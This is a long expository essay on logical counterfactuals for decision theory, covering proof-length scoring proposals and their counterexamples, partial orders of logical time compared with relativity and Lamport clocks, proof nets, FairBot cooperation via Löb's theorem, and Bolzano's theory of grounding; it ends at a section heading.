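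Proof length doesn't show which way the arrows should run. The conjecture makes PA's inconsistency a consequence of action 1, and action 1 a consequence of PA's inconsistency. The second makes sense, because an inconsistent PA would make the agent's search succeed. But in a diagram without loops, at least one of two facts is not downstream of the other, so setting the other can't change it. If setting either fact to true makes the other true, the one that isn't downstream must already be true, which makes the other true as well. Here neither is true, so provable implication can't supply the arrows of a loop-free diagram that treats them as separate facts.

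*Optimal and Causal Counterfactual Worlds* describes a related test for any account of logical counterfactuals. If two sentences are clearly counterfactual consequences of each other, but supposing one leads to a different world than supposing the other, no loop-free diagram can give the correct counterfactuals.

### Scoring statements by proof length

A later workshop produced a revised proposal. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited*, which came out of a conversation with Jonathan Lee and Holger Dell, starts from a set of axioms that includes the supposition, such as "the agent takes action 1". Let $d(s)$ be the length of the shortest proof of a statement $s$ from these axioms, or infinity if there is no proof. The score of $s$ is

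$$\nu(s) = \frac{d(\text{not-}s)}{d(\text{not-}s) + d(s)}.$$

If $s$ has a short proof and its negation has a long one, the score is close to 1. If only $s$ has a proof, the score is exactly 1. If the axioms contradict each other, as they do when they refute the supposition, every statement has a proof, and the scores depend on which proofs are short.

The scores become less extreme when the contradiction has a short proof. Suppose the shortest proof of a contradiction has $N$ lines. One more line then proves any statement, so no proof needs more than $N + 1$ lines and every score lies between $1/(N + 2)$ and $(N + 1)/(N + 2)$. If $N = 8$, the scores lie between 0.1 and 0.9. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* suggests that this may be an advantage. A mathematician can say a lot about what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, since its proof is long, but very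 little about what would follow if 1 + 1 were 3. But the scores don't fit every case, since mathematicians before Bertrand Russell found his paradox reasoned mostly coherently about sets from axioms that lead to a contradiction in a few steps.

A comment on the proposal also shows that two different payoffs can't both get a score much above 2/3, if it is easy to prove that they differ. Putting a proof of one payoff together with a proof of the other gives a contradiction, so their lengths must add up to about $N$ or more. At least one of the proofs therefore has about $N/2$ lines or more. The negation of that payoff needs at most about $N$ lines, so its score is at most about

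$$\frac{N}{N + N/2} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

In Eisenstat's example, the score depends on whether Con(PA) is among the axioms. From the axioms of PA plus "the agent takes action 1", one can prove that the agent gets 0 but not that it doesn't. So a payoff of 0 scores 1, and a payoff of 10 scores 0.

If we add Con(PA), we can prove very quickly that the agent gets 10, because it takes action 1, PA is consistent, and action 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent. The axioms now contradict each other, so they still prove that it gets 0, but the known proof is longer because it uses Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. A payoff of 10 therefore scores near 1, and a payoff of 0 scores near 0. The agent, the payoffs and the supposition are unchanged, so the answer reversed because we added one axiom that almost everyone who uses PA believes.

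The revised proposal uses a series of systems, PA+1, PA+2 and so on, each of which adds the statement that the previous one is consistent. This is meant to avoid an arbitrary choice of axioms. The conjecture is that the correct counterfactuals are those that score highly once the system is far enough along the series. This is more definite than Garrabrant's version, and it gives the intuitive answer of 10 in the example.

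But proof lengths also depend on which axioms someone chooses for each system in the series. As another comment points out, mathematicians speed up their work by adding useful theorems to their starting points, and the contradiction in Eisenstat's example is much easier to find with Gödel's theorem already available. To see how much this could matter, suppose the axioms are those of PA plus Con(PA) and "the agent takes action 1", and the proofs have the lengths in the first row of this table. All the lengths are invented.

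| Theorem of PA added as an axiom | Lines to prove "it gets 10" | Lines to prove "it doesn't get 10" | Score of "it gets 10" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 990 | 0.99 |
| Gödel's second incompleteness theorem for PA | 10 | 30 | 0.75 |
| "If the agent takes action 1, it gets 0" | 10 | 5 | 0.33 |

Unlike Con(PA), neither added statement gives PA any new theorems. But the second brings the score below a half, which makes 10 the less favoured answer again. The same trick that reversed the order of 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4 now reverses an answer about what an agent would have got.

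The commenter responded by accepting that counterfactuals depend on the mind that considers them. We could replace the shortest proof with the proof that a particular search would find. Mathematicians were slow to notice Russell's paradox, so it was far away by their own measure of distance. That would explain why they could reason sensibly without noticing it.

### The second counterexample

Eisenstat also found a case where a version of the revised proposal seems to go wrong even with the axioms fixed. Let X be a mathematical statement that has nothing to do with the agent, and suppose neither X nor its negation has a short proof. For example, X might be that some very distant digit of $\pi$ is even, assuming there is no quick way to find out. Action 1 gives the agent 10 if X is true and 0 if it is false. Action 2 gives it 5. The agent takes action 1 only if PA has a short proof of "if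 the agent takes action 1, it gets 10".

There is no such proof, so the agent takes action 2. If there were one, the agent would take action 1, and PA could prove this and therefore prove that the agent gets 10. That would give a fairly short proof that the digit is even, and we have assumed that none exists.

Now suppose that the agent takes action 1, and add an axiom scheme stating that whatever PA proves is true. The agent must have found a proof that action 1 yields 10, so by the axiom scheme it gets 10. The proof that it gets 10 is only a few lines long and doesn't depend on whether the digit is even or odd.

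There should be no comparably short proof that the agent gets 0, because such a proof would show that the digit is odd, and assuming something about the agent shouldn't make that easier to prove. This step isn't fully rigorous, since the axioms contradict each other and a proof could use the contradiction. But the obvious way to find the contradiction is to check that the agent's search fails, which takes a long time. If the argument is right, the score favours 10 even if the digit is odd and action 1 would have given the agent 0. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* now opens with a note that this version of the conjecture fails too.

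One commenter wasn't convinced at first, because 10 seemed a clear consequence of the axioms, but then saw that the proof reasons from the action back to the mathematical facts behind it, as in the first counterexample. Still, the commenter thought that some reasoning of this kind might be necessary. You could avoid it by replacing the agent's program with a fixed action wherever it appears in the environment. That would work for exact copies, but it would miss a different program that chooses by checking the same mathematical facts, and an agent facing such a program needs to know that their choices are related.

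So there are two separate faults. The answer varies with the system, as it did when we added Con(PA) or a lemma, and it can be wrong within a single system. Better axioms don't necessarily fix the second fault. Suppose we add the fact that the digit is odd to the axioms of the second example. If "it gets 0" now takes 10 lines to prove and "it doesn't get 0" takes 15 (both numbers are invented), then a payoff of 0 scores only 15/25 = 0.6. The right answer is now an axiom, but there is still a short backward proof.

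So even a canonical measure of proof length wouldn't be enough to define logical counterfactuals. Anyone can check that adding an axiom changes the score, but the evidence for the second fault, that an answer is wrong, rests on intuition about what would have happened. Nobody has a definition of correct logical counterfactuals to compare the answer with.

### Counterfactual induction

Later proposals still used proof length, but in more elaborate ways. Alex Appel's counterfactual induction builds on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. The method works like a market in which traders buy and sell shares in statements, and the prices serve as probabilities.

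You could try to get counterfactuals from such a market by using conditional probabilities. But once the market has learned that a supposition is false, its price is close to zero, and traders can then distort probabilities conditional on it very cheaply. Appel therefore wanted shares whose value depends on proof lengths. In the first version, the value of $\varphi$ in the imaginary world where A is true is

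$$V_A(\varphi) = \frac{\text{length of the shortest refutation of A and } \varphi \text{ together}}{\text{length of the shortest refutation of A}}.$$

If A takes 1,000 lines to refute on its own but only 50 together with $\varphi$, then $\varphi$ has a value of 0.05, so it fits badly into the world where A is true.

This doesn't quite work, because a statement that has nothing to do with A can have a value of 1, and so can its negation. Appel therefore used an adjusted version of the ratio as an upper limit and added some conditions. The values of a statement and its negation must add up to 1, A itself must have the value 1, and statements that are equivalent by propositional logic, given A, must have the same value. The value of "$\varphi$ or $\psi$" also can't exceed the sum of the values of $\varphi$ and $\psi$. Appel believed that values satisfying all these conditions always exist if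 propositional logic alone can't refute A, but had no proof.

The values needn't behave like probabilities. Suppose that exactly one of four events happens, and that for every group of one, two or three of them, the statement "one of the events in this group happens" has a value of 1/2. Four of these statements are about groups of three. Their probabilities would have to add up to 3, because each event belongs to three of those groups, but their values add up to only 2. If the market's prices were these values, a trader could buy one share in each of the four statements and make a sure profit of 1.

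Counterfactual induction takes as given a theorem prover that goes through all proofs and reports their lengths, and its answers are well defined for that prover. It also needs rules for counting length. For instance, if refuting A with $\varphi$ takes $L$ lines and refuting A with $\psi$ takes $L'$, then refuting A with "$\varphi$ or $\psi$" must take no more than $L + L'$. These rules don't determine the axioms. If adding a lemma shortened the refutation of A from 1,000 lines to 60 and left the other at 50, the first version's value for $\varphi$ would rise from 0.05 to 0.83.

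### Proposition graphs

Donald Hobson tried to deal with the choice of system directly. *Logical Counterfactuals and Proposition graphs* introduces a series of posts that treat proving a theorem as finding a path through an infinite graph. Every expression is a point in the graph, and rules such as "$p$ and $q$ is equivalent to $q$ and $p$" connect the points. A theorem is a statement that you can reach from "true", and the number of steps on the shortest path replaces proof length.

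Hobson then defines two systems as essentially the same if, roughly, each can be translated into the other, symbol by symbol, so that two expressions are connected in one system exactly when their translations are connected in the other.

One of Hobson's examples has two simple systems for the integers. The first has the operations "add 1" and "subtract 1", and its only rules are that they cancel each other in either order. The second has "add 2", "subtract 3" and "add 5", with four rules, one of which replaces "subtract 3, then add 5" with "add 2". To translate "add 1" into the second system, you subtract 3 and then add 2 twice. To translate "subtract 1", you subtract 3 and add 2 once.

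These translations preserve which expressions are connected, but they don't preserve the distances.

| Fact | Steps in the first system | Steps in the second system |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracting 1 and then adding 1 changes nothing | 1 | 4, by Hobson's path |
| Subtracting 3 and then adding 5 is the same as adding 2 | 3 | 1 |

Hobson's four-step path might not be the shortest, but no rule of the second system gets there in one step. The order of the two facts is therefore reversed, even though the two systems are equivalent by Hobson's definition.

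Hobson planned to consider all equivalent systems and give simpler ones more weight, hoping for a "less arbitrary" account of logical counterfactuals. This is better than picking one system, because no single odd axiomatization could decide the result. But the plan still needs a definition of simplicity. If a simple system is one with a short description, simplicity depends on the machine that reads the description, and Müller's results suggest that there is no neutral machine. Hobson's three posts define equivalence but don't give a formula for the weights or work out a counterfactual.

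Averaging also requires choosing which systems to include. If each statement translates as itself, PA and PA with Con(PA) are not equivalent, because only the second connects Con(PA) to "true". An average over the systems equivalent to either one would therefore leave out the other, even though the choice between these two changed the favoured payoff in Eisenstat's example from 0 to 10.

### Blocking backward inferences

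Neither Appel nor Hobson directly addresses the second fault, the inference from an action back to its causes. One suggestion for blocking it was to use logical time, measured by proof length, and let influence run only forwards. If Con(PA) came before the agent's action, supposing a different action couldn't change whether Con(PA) was true.

Eisenstat agreed that this ordering made intuitive sense in his first example, but thought one that worked in general would be difficult to define. Simply putting the agent's decision before everything else would make everything that provably follows from the decision downstream of it, including PA's inconsistency, which is the mistake the ordering was meant to prevent.

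Measuring time by proof length also brings back the problem of choosing a system. In the same discussion, Daniel Satanove said you could delay every proof of a statement of the form $a + b = c$ by one step and the method would probably work just as well. He concluded that the times should describe how an agent learns theorems rather than a fundamental property of mathematics. Eisenstat saw problems with this view too, because an agent sometimes has to consider alternatives to facts it already knows. But he found it absurd that there should be a fact about whether 417 × 596 = 248,532 comes before or after 251 × 622 = 156,122.

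## Does a partial order, as in relativity, remove the arbitrariness?

A partial order can leave Eisenstat's two multiplications unranked and still put other facts in a definite order, just as some pairs of events in relativity have a definite order in time and others don't. Perhaps the earlier attempts failed only because they tried to rank every pair.

### Events that swap places and events that don't

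Suppose a lamp flashes, and 1 second later a bell rings 2 light-seconds away. (A light-second is the distance light travels in a second, about 300,000 kilometres.) An observer who is moving in the direction from the lamp to the bell measures a different time between the two events. Let $t$ be the original time in seconds, $x$ the distance in light-seconds, and $v$ the observer's speed as a fraction of the speed of light. Special relativity gives the new time as

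$$t' = \frac{t - vx}{\sqrt{1 - v^2}}.$$

Here $t - vx$ is $1 - 2v$, which is negative if the observer moves faster than half the speed of light, so for such an observer the bell rings before the lamp flashes. Now suppose the bell rings 2 seconds after the flash and 1 light-second away. Then $t - vx$ is $2 - v$, which is positive at every speed below the speed of light, so the flash always comes first. The table gives the time in seconds from the flash to the ring.

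| Observer's speed | Bell 1 second later, 2 light-seconds away | Bell 2 seconds later, 1 light-second away |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.73 |
| 0.6 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| 0.8 | −1 | 2 |

The difference is whether light from the lamp can reach the bell before it rings. If the bell is 2 light-seconds away and rings 1 second after the flash, the light arrives a second too late. Thomas explains in *Violating causality* that the future light cone of the flash consists of the events a signal from it could reach at the speed of light or slower. Two events outside each other's light cones are spacelike separated, and their order depends on the observer.

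In relativity's partial order, one event comes before another if all observers find it earlier or, equivalently, if a signal from it could reach the other. The limit on signal speed explains why the observers agree.

### From events to logical facts

In 2018 Scott Garrabrant carried this idea over to logic. He pictured the world as a network of facts connected by arrows of influence, with you as one of the points. If a path of arrows leads from a fact to you, the fact is in your past and you can observe it. If a path leads from you to a fact, the fact is in your future and you control it. All other facts are spacelike separated from you. Someone working out the whole network could work out any one of these before or after working out your output, because neither affects the other.

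Garrabrant used this to say where ordinary probability applies. The usual arguments for ordinary probability assume that believing something doesn't affect whether it is true. That is right for facts spacelike separated from you, but not for the sentence "You assign this sentence a probability below 1/2", which is in your future.

Eisenstat's two multiplications would presumably be spacelike separated in any sensible network. But Garrabrant's definitions require a network whose arrows are already drawn, and decision theorists didn't know how to draw them.

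Leslie Lamport defined a partial order on events in a network of computers in his 1978 paper *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*. One event happened before another if you can get from the first to the second by moving forward within a single process, following messages from sending to receipt, or both. Two events are concurrent if neither happened before the other.

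For example, suppose that process P goes through events $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$, process Q goes through $q_1$ and $q_2$, and P sends a message at $p_2$ that Q receives at $q_2$. Then $p_1$ and $p_2$ happened before $q_2$, but $q_1$ is concurrent with every event in P.

Lamport also describes how to extend the partial order to a total order. Each process numbers its events with a counter, and a process that receives a message moves its counter past the number sent with it. If both counters start at 1, P's events get the numbers 1, 2 and 3, and Q's get 1 and 3, so $q_1$ comes before $p_3$. If Q's counter starts at 10 instead, its events get 10 and 11, so $q_1$ comes after $p_3$. Both numberings obey the rules. Lamport concludes that only the partial order is "uniquely determined by the system of events". *Light Cone Consistency* (Landers and Kramer, 2026) compares a single order of concurrent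 operations to a preferred frame in relativity. No observer can find such a frame in the events, and someone has to manufacture it. Ranking all theorems by proof length similarly requires choosing a formal system.

The partial order itself depends on which messages count. In one of Lamport's examples, someone makes a request on a computer and then phones a friend in another city, who makes a second request on a different computer. The phone call isn't part of the computer system, so the system can treat the friend's request as the earlier one.

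Lamport notes that relativity orders events by the messages that could be sent, whereas he counts only messages that processes actually send, because he wants to judge a system by what it did. The same difference arises in logic, where a written proof corresponds to the messages actually sent, and all possible proofs correspond to the messages that could be sent.

### Agents without a single clock

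The essay *Against Time in Agent Models* argues that models of agents should use a partial order as well, because agents and their surroundings have many parts that work in parallel. It gives a proof that a single timeline isn't enough. Suppose one process does step $a$ and then step $b$, while another does step $c$ at an unpredictable moment. Neither $a$ nor $b$ is reliably before or after $c$, so a timeline can at best give each of them the same time as $c$. But then $a$ and $b$ also have the same time, although $b$ always follows $a$.

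A comment on the essay proposes reading logical time as growing information about a computation. Suppose a program prints the digits of $\pi$ on one screen and those of $\sqrt{2}$ on another. The state of having seen 3.1 on the first screen is earlier than that of having seen 3.14. Having seen three digits of $\pi$ and none of $\sqrt{2}$ is neither earlier nor later than having seen three digits of $\sqrt{2}$ and none of $\pi$, but both are earlier than having seen all six digits. Once true, the statement "a 4 has appeared" stays true as more digits appear, but "no 5 has appeared" can become false.

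The commenter hoped that an agent could avoid spurious proofs by reasoning from the moment of its decision, using only statements that stay true. When another reader asked for details, the commenter admitted having "just a sense of direction and a lot of theory to study". The idea gives "earlier" a clear meaning, but it orders observations of a given computation. Someone still has to choose the computation and decide what counts as an observation.

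### Formal systems as observers

We can treat formal systems the way relativity treats observers, and put theorem A before theorem B only if A has the shorter proof in every axiomatization of the theorems of PA. This defines a partial order without choosing any particular axioms.

A partial order leaves almost all logical facts unordered. If two theorems A and B aren't already axioms, the reversal argument shows that adding A as an axiom puts A first and adding B puts B first, so they have no fixed order. The axioms of arithmetic don't keep their order either, since we can replace them with padded versions. Counting symbols instead of lines gives the same result. All facts that depend on the arithmetical axioms are therefore unordered relative to each other, like spacelike separated events in relativity.

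This order passes the test for being canonical, because changing the axioms can't change it. But it is useless for decision theory, because it allows no arrows between facts. An agent using it in a Prisoner's Dilemma with its twin would have to treat the twin's move as independent of its own, so it would defect.

Relativity doesn't have this problem because it counts only the times that observers slower than light would measure, and the speed of light is a measured fact about the world. If every possible labelling of events counted, no two events would keep their order. For example, you could label each event with $t - 3x$ instead of a time. If the bell rings 2 seconds after the flash and 1 light-second away, the flash gets the label 0 and the bell gets −1, so the bell comes first.

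### What could play the part of the light cone?

We could also restrict the formal systems, for instance by admitting only systems in which no theorem's shortest proof is more than 10 times as long as in another admitted system. Two theorems whose proof lengths differ enough would then come in the same order in every admitted system, as with proof systems that simulate each other. If A takes 5 lines in one of the systems and B takes more than 500, B comes after A in all of them.

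The number 10 has a role like that of the speed of light, but nothing determines its value. If we allow a factor of 100, B needs more than 50,000 lines to be safely after A. Even after we agree on a factor, we still have to choose which systems to admit. Suppose a theorem takes 40 lines to prove in PA. If we add it to PA as an axiom, it takes one line, so a factor of 10 doesn't let us admit both PA and the extended system. We have to decide which one to admit, and the partial order was supposed to make that kind of choice unnecessary.

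Another possible order is based on what follows from a statement. Wolfram Science's *Gravitational and Relativistic Effects in Metamathematics* calls the entailment cone, which contains what you can reach from a starting point by rules of inference, "the direct analog of the light cone in physics". Relativity's order similarly counts every signal that could be sent.

Among the theorems of PA, every theorem lies in the cone of every other, just as every theorem logically implies every other. This is true even if a derivation must use its starting point. To get from A to B, you can prove B from the axioms, combine it with A to get "A and B", and then drop A. In relativity, by contrast, two events are never in each other's future, except in some exotic cases. Counting steps would distinguish the cones by which theorems can be reached within a given number of steps, but that number depends on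 the rules.

Stephen Wolfram tries to avoid choosing any particular rules. His *The Physicalization of Metamathematics and Its Implications for the Foundations of Mathematics* (2022) proposes that mathematics and physics both emerge when observers sample a unique structure called the ruliad. *Refuting the Metaphysics of Wolfram and Tegmark* (2024) objects that Wolfram avoids the question of why one rule holds rather than another by claiming that all rules run. Including every rule also doesn't help to order theorems, because, as shown above, no order holds in all formal systems. The theory would have to explain why some observers count and others don't.

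The restriction could come from outside proof theory, for example if some truths hold because of others, a relation philosophers call grounding.

### The order inside one proof

The comparison with relativity works much better if we look, as Lamport does, at a single record of what someone did. The ten-line proof of 2 + 2 = 4 below uses ordinary numerals instead of strokes where possible. The last column lists the lines that each line uses.

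| Line | Statement | Uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $x + 0 = x$ | axiom |
| 2 | $2 + 0 = 2$ | 1 |
| 3 | $(2 + 0)' = 3$ | 2 |
| 4 | $x + y' = (x + y)'$ | axiom |
| 5 | $2 + y' = (2 + y)'$ | 4 |
| 6 | $2 + 1 = (2 + 0)'$ | 5 |
| 7 | $2 + 1 = 3$ | 3, 6 |
| 8 | $(2 + 1)' = 4$ | 7 |
| 9 | $2 + 2 = (2 + 1)'$ | 5 |
| 10 | $2 + 2 = 4$ | 8, 9 |

If each line must come after the lines it uses, 110 of the 3,628,800 possible arrangements remain. Of the 45 pairs of lines, 30 have the same order in all 110 arrangements. For example, line 3 always comes before line 7, but it can come before or after line 6. The arrangements are like observers in relativity, and a line's future light cone contains the lines that use it, directly or indirectly. Nobody has to choose an arrangement, because the partial order is the same in all of them.

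Programs work the same way. If a program multiplies 3 by 4, multiplies 5 by 6 and adds the results, the multiplications can happen in either order, but the addition must come after both. Swapping neighbouring steps that don't affect each other changes the order of events but not the data flow (which results go into which steps).

You still have to know what counts as a step. A comment on *Against Time in Agent Models* describes two programs running in parallel, with X and Y both starting at 0. One writes 1 to X and then reads Y, while the other writes 1 to Y and then reads X. If these are four indivisible steps in some order, the last read comes after both writes, so at least one program reads 1. With some kinds of computer memory, both can read 0, because reading and writing aren't indivisible. The partial order of the four steps is then the wrong description, and you need one with smaller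 steps.

### Proof nets

Logicians have tried to write proofs in a way that shows only the dependencies. In Gentzen's sequent calculus, even two rules that work on different parts of a statement have to go one after the other. *Proof Nets and the Identity of Proofs* (Straßburger, 2006) describes Jean-Yves Girard's alternative, which represents proofs as graphs called proof nets. They work best in Girard's linear logic, where a proof normally has to use each assumption exactly once. For a simple part of this logic, two sequent proofs have the same net exactly when you can turn one into the other by reordering independent rules.

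Proof nets become more complicated when we add units, constants that behave somewhat like "true" and "false". A net then needs extra links to show where each negative unit attaches to the rest of the proof, and the same proof allows different attachments. *Canonical Proof Nets for Intuitionistic Multiplicative Linear Logic* (Acclavio, Heijtjes and Hughes, 2026) explains an earlier result that no fast translation can give the same net to all proofs that differ only by swaps, if nets must also be quick to check, unless P equals PSPACE. That would mean that every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory is also solvable in polynomial time.

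The obstacle is that the nets are hard to compute. You could represent a proof by the set of all its possible nets, but this set can be exponentially large. Acclavio and colleagues show that the intuitionistic version of the logic avoids this problem. Every net in that version contains paths leading towards the conclusion, and moving each link as far as possible along them gives the link a unique place.

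For ordinary classical logic, it is less clear which differences between proofs to ignore. Straßburger reported in 2006 that there was no generally accepted account of when two classical proofs are the same. *Canonical proof nets for classical logic* (2012) described nets that can be checked in polynomial time and that stay the same when independent rules swap places, but these nets correspond to a new version of the sequent calculus. So even this order depends partly on the starting calculus.

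### One fact, many derivations

Each proof has a proof net, but a theorem can have many proofs with different nets. Suppose you have two identical coins and owe one to each of two people. You can pay the debts in two ways, depending on who gets which coin. In linear logic, the statement that two copies of $a$ give two copies of $a$ also has two proofs with different nets, and swapping steps cannot turn one proof into the other. Straßburger gives an example in which four proofs of a single statement have three different nets between them.

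The same is true of ordinary calculations. Consider the facts that 417 × 596 = 248,532 and that 417 × 596 is even. One program adds 417 to itself until it has 596 copies, gets 248,532, and then checks that the last digit is even. This program derives the value of the product before the fact that it is even. Another program uses the school method, which starts with 7 × 6 = 42. It writes down the 2, which is enough to show that the product is even, and computes the other digits later. A third program checks only the last digits of the two factors and never computes the product.

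Each program has a definite data flow, but the first computes the parity after the product, the second computes it before the product, and the third computes it without the product. The facts are the same in all three, so the facts alone don't determine which comes first.

We could say that A comes before B only if every derivation of B goes through A. This gives some order in the system without lemmas, where Pudlak's proofs that $E_n$ has property $I$ must use every step from one number to the next, so the step from 7 to 8 comes before the conclusion about 16 in all of them. With lemmas, a proof can skip most of the steps when $n$ is large. If we add the conclusion as an axiom, a proof can skip all of them, so the order still depends on which systems we admit.

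*When are two algorithms the same?* (Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich, 2008) argues that no precise rule can determine which programs express the same algorithm. This counts against the idea that we could find one natural algorithm behind each fact by ignoring minor differences between programs. The paper's main example is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 48 and 18, the version with division finds the remainders 12, 6 and 0, so the answer is 6. The version with subtraction starts with 48 − 18 = 30, a fact that the other version never uses. Most mathematicians call both versions Euclid's algorithm. On a Turing machine that writes numbers as rows of strokes, the two become the same program, because the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly.

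Blass and colleagues also describe chains of small changes to an algorithm. Quicksort sorts a list by first picking one item and separating the smaller items from the larger ones. One version picks the median of three items. Using five instead of three hardly seems to make it a new algorithm, nor does going from five to seven. But if you continue until you take the median of the whole list, finding that item is practically as hard as sorting, and few people would still call the method quicksort. If each small change preserves the algorithm, the whole chain should too, but it doesn't seem to.

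A later paper with the same title, *When are two algorithms the same?* (2025), responds to such problems by measuring the distance between programs instead of sorting them into groups. The measure comes from algorithmic information theory, the theory of Kolmogorov complexity, so the choice of machine may matter here too.

The order inside a program is objective, but it also leaves out the connection between identical agents that decision theorists wanted to capture. Two such agents in separate rooms run separate copies of their program. No data passes between the copies, so the agents' choices are concurrent by Lamport's definition.

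### Loops

Some facts also seem to depend on each other, which no partial order allows. Lamport assumes that no event happens before itself, because a system in which one did wouldn't seem physically meaningful. Borrill (2026), in *Lamport's Arrow of Time*, objects that physics doesn't guarantee this. General relativity permits closed loops in time, and quantum experiments have produced processes in which two operations have no definite order. Lamport's order leaves concurrent events unordered, as relativity does, so Borrill seems mistaken in also complaining that it requires more agreement than relativity allows.

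Programs that reason about each other can produce loops without unusual physics. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, study programs that play the game after reading each other's source code. If each tries to simulate the other before it chooses, neither ever finishes. FairBot instead looks for a proof in PA that its opponent cooperates with it. It cooperates if there is one and defects otherwise.

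When two FairBots meet, they cooperate, even though each one's cooperation depends on a proof that the other cooperates and neither can go first. This follows from a theorem by the logician Martin Löb, which says that for any statement S, if PA proves "if PA proves S, then S is true", then PA proves S. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

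1. PA proves "if PA proves A, then B", because that is how the second FairBot works. For the same reason, PA proves "if PA proves B, then A".
2. If PA proves "A and B", it proves both A and B separately. From step 1, PA can therefore prove "if PA proves 'A and B', then A and B".
3. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B". Each FairBot finds the proof it is looking for and cooperates.

FairBot searches through proofs of any length, but a version that stops at some length $N$ also works if $N$ is large enough. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), Duclaux and colleagues have checked this kind of cooperation by machine.

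*In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* lists four ways in which two decisions can be related. Neither can use information about the other, only the first can, only the second can, or both can. A partial order can represent the first three relations but not the fourth, which is a loop.

The existence of a loop doesn't determine its outcome. The same essay describes RaifBot, which defects if it can prove that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates. Two RaifBots defect against each other, by the same argument with defection in place of cooperation. Another program, ContrarianBot, defects if it can prove that its opponent cooperates, and otherwise cooperates. If a ContrarianBot could prove that its copy cooperates, the copy could prove the same about it and would defect, so the proof's conclusion would be false. If the proof system proves only truths, no such proof exists, so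 both copies cooperate, but the system can't prove that they do.

Without a limit $N$, the two FairBots' choices depend on each other, though neither comes first, and this dependence survives many changes of formalism. Barasz and colleagues contrast FairBot with CliqueBot, which cooperates only with exact copies of its own source code. Two CliqueBots defect against each other if their programmers used different encodings, but two FairBots still cooperate if they use different programming languages, or even incompatible formal systems. For example, one can search for proofs in PA plus the statement that PA is inconsistent, while the other uses PA plus Con(PA). They cooperate as long as both systems prove everything provable in some shared system where the argument above works. The versions with a limit $N$ are less stable, because changing the axioms can change how long the proofs are.

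An earlier fact that explains both choices might remove the loop. Garrabrant suggested that an abstract proof of cooperation might come before the detailed runs of the two programs. Arrows would then lead from the proof to both choices, with none between the choices. But he noted that the details of a run normally determine any abstract description of it, so an arrow should lead from the run to the description. We could put one copy of the description before the run and another after it, but the copies would contain the same information, and nothing in Pearl's theory would prevent us from swapping them.

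## Have philosophers found an objective order among truths?

Proof length, order of discovery and amount of computation all describe how someone derives a fact. Philosophers since Aristotle have thought that some truths hold because of others, which would give truths an order that doesn't depend on how anyone derives them. A good proof follows this order, but a proof can be valid without following it.

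To help decision theorists, such an order would have to be canonical, cover facts about what programs output, and give a direction.

### Proofs that explain

In the *Posterior Analytics*, Aristotle distinguished what is prior to us from what is prior by nature. What we perceive comes first for us, while the general truths furthest from perception come first by nature. One of his examples is about the planets. Suppose that heavenly bodies twinkle if and only if they are far away. You can then prove that the planets are near from the fact that they don't twinkle, or prove that they don't twinkle from the fact that they are near. Both proofs are valid, but only the one that starts from nearness gives the reason for its conclusion.

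We can't tell from logic alone which proof gives the reason, since each fact implies the other under this supposition. We know which one does because distance affects how a light looks, and not the other way round. Numbers don't affect each other, so in mathematics something else would have to determine which proof gives the reason.

Bernard Bolzano tried to describe this direction for truths in general in *Wissenschaftslehre* (*Theory of Science*, 1837). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bolzano's Logic* (2007), he followed Aristotle in separating proofs that only convince us that something is the case from proofs that also show why. A proof of the second kind follows a relation between truths that Bolzano called *Abfolge* (ground and consequence), and that philosophers now usually call grounding. The relation holds between propositions, which for Bolzano are the meanings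 of sentences, whether or not anyone thinks or writes them. A change of notation therefore shouldn't affect the order.

*Explanation in Metaphysics and Bolzano's Theory of Ground and Consequence* (Betti, 2010) discusses two of Bolzano's examples. The first is that thermometers stand higher in summer than in winter because it is warmer in summer, and not vice versa. The second concerns two points $a$ and $b$, with a circle drawn around each that passes through the other. Bolzano thinks that the circles intersect because there is a third point whose distance from both $a$ and $b$ equals the distance between them. In the first proof of the *Elements*, Euclid draws the two circles and uses a point where they cross as the third corner of an equilateral triangle. If Bolzano is right, Euclid's proof reverses the objective order.

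### Ground and deducibility

Bolzano distinguished grounding from deducibility, his version of logical consequence. Deducibility depends on which parts of the sentences we choose to vary. A conclusion is deducible from some premises if at least one replacement for these parts makes the premises and conclusion all true, and every replacement that makes the premises true also makes the conclusion true. In the thermometer example, if we vary "summer" and "winter", each statement is deducible from the other, but only one of them grounds the other.

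Grounding differs from deducibility in other ways. Only truths have grounds, whereas you can deduce falsehoods from falsehoods. A truth never grounds itself, but you can usually deduce a statement from itself. You can often combine two deductions into one, but Bolzano counts only immediate grounds, so if A grounds B and B grounds C, A does not ground C. He calls A a supporting truth of C instead. He also holds that each truth has at most one complete ground, which may consist of several truths.

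Since grounding never runs both ways, two truths can't ground each other. This asymmetry alone would still allow a loop of three, in which A grounds B, B grounds C and C grounds A. Bolzano excludes longer loops too, because he denies that a truth can be one of its own supporting truths. Yudkowsky and Soares's diagrams need this kind of order. But Bolzano doesn't derive the asymmetry from anything more basic. He says he can't define grounding and suspects that the concept is simple, so he describes it by listing claims about it that he thinks are true. The support for the asymmetry comes from examples like the thermometer.

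Because grounding relates only truths, it doesn't tell us what would follow if a program's output were different. Deducibility may be more useful there. As Rolf George points out in an introduction that Brandom excerpts in *Quotes from Bolzano’s Wissenschaftslehre*, nothing follows from contradictory premises in Bolzano's logic, whereas everything does in modern logic. If we suppose that 3 + 4 = 8 and vary all three numbers, it follows from "8 is even" that 3 + 4 is even, because any numbers that make both premises true also make the conclusion true. It doesn't follow that 3 + 4 is odd. The same holds if we vary only the 3 and the 4. But if we vary nothing that could make "3 + 4 = 8" true, nothing follows. So false suppositions can have sensible consequences, but which ones they have depends on which parts someone chooses to vary.

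### Simplicity as a guide

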